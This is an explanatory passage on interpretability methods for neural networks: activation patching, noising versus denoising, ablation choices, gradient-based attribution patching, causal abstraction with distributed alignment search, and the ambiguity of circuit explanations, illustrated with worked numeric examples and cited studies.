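Researchers use activation patching mostly on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

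Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the method with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". To find out which activations account for the difference, we run the model three times:

1. Run the source prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and save its activations.
2. Run the target prompt, about the Colosseum, and record the output.
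3. Run the target prompt again, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.

Lincroft and colleagues changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris" by copying the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower". Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and token position, or for every attention head. Some methods learn which part of an activation to replace and leave the rest unchanged.

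The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it as

score = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

If LD is 4 in the source run, −5 in the target run and 1 after patching, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved LD to its value in the source run. A negative score means the patch moved LD away from that value.

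Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because probabilities can miss components that work against the correct answer. A probability already close to zero has little room to fall. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) add that probabilities react unevenly to changes in logits, which makes the score noisy. They studied how models count letters in words, and used only prompt pairs whose logit differences were more than 0.5 apart. The score is divided by this gap, so a gap near zero would turn trivial changes into large scores.

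Choosing the logit difference as the metric also involves a judgement about which effects matter. A component that detects that a city should come next may raise the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, and so score zero.

### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

Activations can be copied in either direction between the two prompts. Researchers call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that neither result implies the other.

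Suppose the output depends on two units, a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how much the output changes when we patch only a.

| Output | Denoising a | Noising a |
|---|---|---|
| min(a, b), which needs both units | 0 | 1 |
| max(a, b), for which either unit is enough | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 |

Denoising copies unit a's clean activation into the corrupted run. It misses a's effect when the output needs both a and b, because b still has its corrupted value. Noising, which copies a's corrupted activation into the clean run, misses the effect when either unit is enough, because b still has its clean value. The two directions agree only when the output is the sum of the two units.

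In Nora's network, as in the sum, copying in either direction changes the score by the same amount. Copying the surplus of the applicant who earned 60 and owed 15 into Nora's run (denoising) raised her score by 25 points. Copying her surplus into that applicant's run lowers the score by 25 points, from 10 to −15.

A component that restores the behaviour by itself may be only the last step of a longer process. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head did.

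### Choosing the source prompt

A patching experiment can locate only components that respond to the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give several examples of prompts whose activations could be copied into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that process the language and may not affect factual recall. If the two prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads, patching will not locate a component that only represents the fact that the answer is a country.

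The same choice comes up in indirect object identification, a standard test task for these methods. The prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should answer "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corrupted prompts can reveal:

| Names in the corrupted prompt, in order | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Where the model represents which name is the answer and its position |
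| Mary, John, Mary | Where it represents which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | Components that depend on a name being repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

The counterfactual "if the sentence had been different" does not specify which other sentence to consider. Stalnaker's and Lewis's account resolves this by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to the actual world. In a patching experiment, the researcher chooses the alternative by writing a second, "corrupted" prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, remark that this prompt "essentially defines the task". They studied multiple-choice questions using two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swapped the letter of the correct option and one that swapped its content. Their experiments suggest that models first select an option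 by its content and only later determine which letter to output.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for components, and a wide range of changes when checking that a proposed circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) is complete. But using a wider range of sources does not necessarily lead to components with more general representations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested relations such as "is the opposite of" in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They patched the average activation over clean prompts into runs on corrupted prompts, which contained examples with the relation scrambled. They ranked attention heads by the effect of patching them, and separately by how similar each head's outputs were for the same relation in different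 formats.

The two lists shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models tested, and at most four of their top 20. Patching from one format into another still found the heads from the first list. A copied activation can therefore have the right effect in a new format even though the head represents the relation differently there, which means that activations in two runs can have similar effects without being similar themselves.

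### Interactions that grow with distance

Noising and denoising disagree when a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this disagreement. Let Y(s, t) be the output when a component takes its value from run s and everything that bypasses it takes its value from run t. With c for the clean run and r for the corrupted run,

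- denoising effect = Y(c, r) − Y(r, r)
- noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(r, c)
- interaction = Y(c, c) − Y(r, c) − Y(c, r) + Y(r, r)

The noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. In the table of two units, the interaction is 1 for the minimum, −1 for the maximum and 0 for the sum. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component.

For a smooth output, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

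|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ K

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and K is the greatest curvature of the output between the runs. If the output is the product of the component and the bypass, the interaction is exactly δ_M times δ_B, so halving both changes reduces it to a quarter of its size. If the output is just the sum of their separate effects, as in Nora's score, the interaction is zero however large the changes are.

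To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Since only the head's activation was changing, the formula predicts this if the curvature stays about the same.

They also ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by noising effect and by denoising effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.513 for a task of completing year ranges, where the prompts were less similar. Different tasks may also use parts of the network that are more or less curved, so the best comparison is between two versions of the same task. On indirect object identification, the correlation was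 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. The correlation could be much lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 on the three-name version in GPT-2 medium.

Using a very similar prompt as the source can hide relevant components. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, noising left all four of the task's induction heads (which respond to repeated patterns) out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt had three different names, one of these heads came second. A name still repeats after the swap, so the activations of heads that detect repetition probably differ less between the two prompts. A closer source makes the two patching directions agree more, but partly because they then test a narrower range of differences between prompts.

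Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction in small transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers use to test patching methods. The interaction was practically zero for every component in 99 of 129 programs. A method can therefore do well on these tests without handling the interactions that occur in trained models.

### Noise and ablation in place of a second prompt

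Writing matched prompts takes work. In an early study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues instead made the corrupted run by adding random Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the input. They then restored clean activations in several neighbouring MLP layers at a time and found that the effects were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

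Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of matched prompts. When they added noise to the subject, there was a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was far less noticeable when they replaced the subject with a similar one. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

Zhang and Nanda also identified different heads for indirect object identification depending on the kind of corruption. Using probability as the measure, they found three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name when they replaced a name, and two when they added noise. They found one of the two heads that detect the duplicate with noise, and neither with replacement. Noise also made an early head that helps with the task appear to harm it. On clean prompts this head attends from the second "John" to the first, but adding noise mostly removed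 this pattern.

They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, but they call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Researchers who use noise must also choose its strength, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

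Ablation needs a replacement value but no corrupted prompt. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation copies the component's value from another input. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the model's average loss.

To compare them, suppose the burden unit in Nora's network is 0 for three quarters of applicants and 20 for the rest. Nora's burden is 10 and her score is −20. For optimal ablation, let the loss be the change in score that the ablation causes, averaged over applicants.

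| Ablation | Replacement for burden | Nora's new score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | 5 | −15 |
| Resample | 0 or 20 | −10 or −30 (−15 on average) |
| Optimal, squared loss | 5 | −15 |
| Optimal, absolute loss | 0 | −10 |

With zero ablation, the burden unit appears to lower Nora's score by 10 points, and with mean ablation, by 5. If resampling draws an applicant with a burden of 20, the unit appears to raise her score by 10. Mean and resample ablation agree on average only because the score is linear. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes a loss, which is the mean for squared loss and the median for absolute loss, so it requires choosing a loss instead of a value.

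Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero usually has no special meaning for an activation. Zero does have a special meaning for the burden unit, where it is the most common value. A poor choice of value can also break the model for uninteresting reasons. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* points out that zeroing all the input tokens destroys performance but teaches us very little.

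### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching avoids a separate forward pass for every component. It estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes gradients for every activation at once. The estimate for an activation a is

(a_source − a_target) · ∇ₐLD

where ∇ₐLD is the rate at which the logit difference changes with a in the target run. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the source value.

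Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1), where a is an activation. This equals a − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing a from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no change. In the other direction, from 3 to 0, the gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3, while the true change is −2. Integrated gradients, applied to the activation, instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 2.

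AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One involves attention, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and one token's score is 10 higher than the other's. That token's weight is about 0.99995, and the gradient of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.00005. Lowering the score by 20 would move nearly all the attention to the other token, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only about 0.001 in the weight. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps.

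The other problem arises when a component has large positive and negative effects that almost cancel. A small error in estimating either one can then hide a real effect. *AtP* therefore randomly drops parts of the backward pass, so that the two estimates no longer cancel every time.

How closely gradient estimates match exact patching seems to depend on the network. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted the instructions in five ways, such as substituting synonyms or reversing directions, and compared the gradient estimates with exact patching on selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

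The estimates for π0.5 were worst when the instruction changed direction, for example from "left" to "right". In four layers they were close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching found clearly negative effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that this change may cross a threshold in the network, as in the ReLU example. Excluding directional changes raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so they are only part of the problem. The experiment compared just two models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show which feature of π0.5 is responsible. Its results are still a good reason to check a sample of gradient estimates by exact patching in each new model.

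In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used gradients averaged along a path. They gave two language models stories about moral disputes, with or without a hint that the story's author was in the wrong. Sampled answers vary too much to compare directly, so they kept the answer fixed and compared next-token probabilities at each position with and without the hint. They then trained a small module to edit the residual stream in a middle layer so that a run on one prompt would give the probabilities of a run on the other.

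Im and colleagues scored the edit at each token by averaging gradients over 16 steps from no edit to the full edit. They then removed edits one at a time and measured the effect. Within a sequence, the median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Using edit size alone as the score gave 0.36 and 0.53. Each correlation used only ten edits, five of them chosen for their high gradient scores. This selection probably favours the gradient scores over edit size and makes the correlations higher than they would be for randomly chosen edits.

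Im and colleagues also trained the module to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its output probabilities. This brought the activations closer to the other run's than training on output probabilities did, but left the outputs further away. In the DeepSeek model, matching activations closed 20.4 per cent of the gap between the two sets of output probabilities, compared with 47.8 per cent for matching outputs. In Gemma, matching activations could widen the gap. The distance between activations counts all errors of the same size equally, but one such error can strongly affect the later layers while another has no effect.

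### Redundant causes and self-repair

Even exact patching can give an effect of zero for a component that matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two such problems known from the philosophy of causation, one of which is redundancy. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither throw caused the break. Likewise, if a network outputs max(a, b) with a = b = 1, setting either unit alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

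Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes some difference. The evidence is better for a related case, in which a backup takes over only when the main cause fails. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy the answer to the output during indirect object identification. When researchers ablated them, other heads began to do the same job.

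This self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that raises a logit by 10 would appear to raise it by about 3. A method that keeps only components with effects above a threshold may therefore drop the head.

In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, denoising one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Its noising effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth, because the interaction was −2.28. Four backup heads ranked between fourth and twelfth under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

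Denoising misses different heads than noising does. Nine heads that detect or pass on information about the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising. The corrupted prompts had no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gave the rest of the network little usable information.

### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

The other problem Mueller raises is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's ducking depended on the boulder, and the hiker's survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

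Three units can model the story of the hiker who ducks a rolling boulder. Let a be 1 if the boulder rolls, let b = a be 1 if the hiker ducks, and let the output be max(0, a − b), which is 1 if the boulder hits the hiker. With a = 1, b is 1 and the output is 0. Setting b to 0 while a stays at 1 changes the output to 1, so the output depends on b. Setting a to 0 changes b to 0, so b depends on a, but the output is still 0, so the output doesn't depend on a.

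The output does not depend on a because a also reaches it by a second route that cancels the first. Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together rule this out. For each value of b, some value of a must be able to produce it, and every path from a to the output must pass through b. Individual neurons and attention heads rarely meet the second condition, since there are usually many routes around them. The whole residual stream after a layer does meet it, but contains too much information to interpret easily.

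A method that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can lose the steps that produce an important intermediate result. Mueller examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a feature that promotes the next number, but no features that lead to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output to be explained, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers. These feed into features for lists of numbers, and then into features for increasing sequences.

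Keeping every local dependence would make the circuit too large to understand. The new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts Mueller used more than the general ability to count. Path patching is a more precise technique that changes a component's value only in the input to one chosen later component, so it can separate a direct effect on the output from one that passes through another component.

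### Patching several components together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising two components A and B together is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction. For max(a, b), the separate effects are both 0 and the cross-interaction is 1, so the effect appears only when both units are ablated together. Larger sets have a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components.

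Joint ablation in GPT-2 small shows that heads described as backups can behave differently from one another. The effect of noising one head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated. Another head hurt performance on the task in the intact model (−0.36) but helped after the ablation (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that noising had ranked low had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Their negative interactions must therefore come from other parts of the network, which their individual scores could not have shown.

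The effect of ablating a circuit also depends on what happens to the other heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so whether they contribute to the task depends on the state of the circuit.

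Testing every combination of heads would settle such questions for a given source and measure, but there are too many. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. The researchers who first described the circuit ablated groups of heads they already suspected of doing the same job, which takes far less computation but requires good guesses.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, as does Mueller. This remedy takes less computation, since it only doubles the number of runs. It finds both units in max(a, b), because restoring either one in the corrupted run raises the output to 1. It can still fail when there are two redundant mechanisms and each needs two parts. Suppose the output is max(min(a, b), min(c, d)), with all four units at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising a changes nothing because min(c,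 d) is still 1, and denoising a changes nothing because b is still 0. The same holds for the other three units. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a compromise between testing single components and testing all combinations. In this example, its first step would give the same result for all four units, leaving no basis for choosing among them.

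## Matching internal subspaces to the variables of an explanation

Even if we found the right group of attention heads, we would still need to work out what they compute. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm as a guess, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover understandable algorithms from networks.

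### An interchange intervention on a network that adds

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we guess that it first computes s = a + b and then outputs s + c. In an interchange intervention, we run this algorithm on a target input but give s the value it has on a source input. We make the corresponding change in the network by activation patching, then compare the algorithm's output with the network's. If the target is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), s becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

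Let the network have two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c
- h₂ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c
- output = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

The output is always a + b + c. The units h₁ and h₂ are 4.2 and 0.6 on the target, and 11 and 3 on the source. Copying h₁ from the source run gives 15.52, copying h₂ gives 6.48, and copying both gives 16. None of these is 12, so a search over units would suggest that the network doesn't represent a + b.

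However, 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ always equals a + b, and 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ always equals c. In these coordinates, the target activation is (3, 3) and the source activation is (9, 7). Copying only the first coordinate from the source to the target gives (9, 3). Converting back gives h₁ = 7.8 and h₂ = 5.4, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

The general condition is that, for every input x and every allowed intervention I on the network,

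τ(L_I(x)) = H_τ(I)(τ(x))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

### Distributed alignment search

We could find the right coordinates for this network by reading its weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn them by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, DAS maps both activations to new coordinates, copies the block of coordinates assigned to the variable from source to target, maps the result back, and runs the rest of the network. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from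 Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, the new activation is

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A(h_target) + D A(h_source)]

where A is the map, I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix that selects the block. The algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap, and training adjusts A to make the network more likely to give that output. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues restrict A to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activation space without changing straight-line distances. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still describes DAS this way. The restriction is also a choice about similarity, because an orthogonal swap produces the activation closest to the target's in straight-line distance among all those in which the block has its new value. Nearest-counterfactual search uses the same distance when the matrix M is the identity. Other invertible linear maps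 can move the activation in other directions, as other choices of M would.

The researcher still chooses the algorithm, the layer and the size of the block, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for the size with a learned mask. Researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may still miss causal structure, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes.

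Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues measured it on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. Guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. For an algorithm that first computes whether each pair matches, DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. By the third layer, DAS was close to chance. For an algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer, so orthogonal maps can fail to fit an algorithm that solves the task. These results are the best of three training runs, measured on the training data.

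A perfect IIA does not show that the network has already computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then split this subspace into two parts that stored the words themselves, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The same test on the equality network scored only at chance, which suggests that this network represents the comparison and not just the objects.

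The same problem arises in a different adding network, where three hidden units store a, b and c, and the output unit adds them all at once. A swap along the direction a + b that changes the sum from 3 to 9 turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3) and gives the predicted output of 12, although no step adds a and b before c. We can also swap a alone in this network, but not in the two-unit network, because its hidden units depend on a and b only through their sum.

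### Resampling what a hypothesis treats as equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is correct, the replacements should not change the network's behaviour. Redwood Research used this method to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network checks whether parentheses balance.

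In the three-unit network, suppose we claim that the first two units matter only through a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can then replace both units' values with their values on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3. Taking them from (0, 3, 9) gives 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, the original output. A more specific hypothesis is that each unit carries a + b separately. We can then resample the units separately, taking the first from (0, 3, 9) and the second from (2, 1, 5). The output is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, so this hypothesis fails.

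The hypothesis therefore specifies which inputs are similar. For the variable a + b, the input (1, 2) is equivalent to (0, 3) but not to (1, 3), although (1, 3) is closer to it in straight-line distance. The methods in earlier sections assume a similarity in order to produce an explanation, whereas here the similarity is part of the explanation and the experiment can show that it is wrong.

The test can be easy to pass when a hypothesis treats very few inputs as equivalent. If every input is equivalent only to itself, resampling changes nothing and any network passes. A pass is much more informative when the hypothesis groups many different inputs together.

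### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

How much of a good match comes from the network, and how much from the map? In the three-unit network, we can make stranger guesses about what it computes before producing the sum:

| Candidate variable | Rest of the algorithm | Simplest kind of map that fits |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | Add c | Orthogonal |
| a − 7b | Add 8b and c | Linear but not orthogonal |
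| a + b² | Subtract b², then add b and c | Non-linear |

For the last of these, suppose the map turns (a, b, c) into (a + b², b, c). It is invertible, because we can recover a by subtracting b². The variable a + b² is 5 on the target (1, 2, 3) and 29 on the source (4, 5, 7). If we swap it in the algorithm, the output is 29 − 4 + 2 + 3 = 30. If we swap it in the network, the first unit becomes 25 and the output is 25 + 2 + 3 = 30. The two agree for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100 per cent, even though only the map squares anything and the network never does.

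The variable a − 7b does not match under an orthogonal map. Raising it by 50 through such a map raises a by 1 and lowers b by 7, so the output falls by 6, but in the algorithm it would rise by 50. A general linear map can raise the variable by raising a alone, and then the match is perfect.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map can be any invertible function in each layer, it can match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

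- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally make. The proof works because each activation identifies its input, so a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation, put it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the spare ones. After a swap, the map's inverse gives an activation that makes the network produce the predicted output. The two-unit network breaks the second assumption, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations.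 No map can recover a + b² from those activations, since its value is 5 for the first input and 3 for the second.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps could be learned by repeating the equality experiment with small invertible neural networks as the maps. IIA was now close to perfect in all three layers, so the earlier drop by the third layer had depended on using linear maps. On an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues think these maps were too small to use the information.

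They also studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the two names appear. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the flexible maps could still fit them after training, though less well. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

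Geiger and colleagues had seen a weaker form of this effect with orthogonal maps. On untrained networks, these maps achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues took this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but that conclusion does not hold for the flexible maps.

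### Restricting the map

The theorem does not show that a program can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. A map that fits only the names used in training is poor evidence for an algorithm that should work with any names. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a sensible minimum requirement, although in their other experiments the flexible maps did generalise to held-out data.

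Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance, as we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. IIA with the linear map was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

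Whether linear maps are enough depends on how networks represent variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite stronger evidence against linearity, including a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts such features as linear but multi-dimensional. DAS can assign several dimensions to one variable.

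Linear maps can also find spurious matches, like the one for a − 7b. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls such matches parasitic because they link causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable. In one task, a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear step made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were safer, but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. *Parasite Features* recommends using more flexible maps where simple ones fail, then carefully checking whether the pathways they find are parasitic.

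An earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, raised the same problem. A complex probe may simply memorise the answer. Researchers proposed penalising complexity or reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled how complex a probe should be. For now I would trust a match more if the map is orthogonal and the match holds on new kinds of input, but this relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which finding a match does not test.

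### Many circuits and algorithms pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of ambiguity without flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total.

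They also started from two hand-picked algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so IIA did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but not significantly further beyond four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

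These numbers may overstate the disagreement, since a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra neuron count as two explanations. But the two algorithms for XOR do use different intermediate steps. Choosing the smallest circuit does little to resolve the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think this would need to be shown.

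Another way to choose between circuits is to test what they leave out. A small experiment in 2026 compared subcircuits of a toy network, treating each as a single component. It used denoising to test whether a subcircuit was sufficient and noising to test whether it was necessary. Two further tests patched everything outside the subcircuit:

- Completeness: do clean activations outside the circuit fail to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run?
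- Independence: does the behaviour survive corrupted activations outside the circuit in a clean run?

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but one scored highest on both of the other tests. This supports the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that an explanation should justify leaving components out. The tests did not show which connections belonged to the circuit, because versions with the same units but different connections received the same scores. The comparison used only four inputs, so it shows that such tests can help but not how often they will.

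*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why agreement under interventions does not determine where a variable is in a network. An algorithm that agrees with a network also agrees with the same network described in any other invertible coordinates. To locate the variable, we have to require that each variable has a separate block, and the blocks we can choose depend on the coordinates.

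### When an operation counts as changing a variable

Suppose we set the first unit of the three-unit network, a, to 25 and leave the others at 2 and 3. Since b is 2, this also sets a + b² to 29 and a − 7b to 11. Which of these three variables we intervened on depends on the algorithm and the map.

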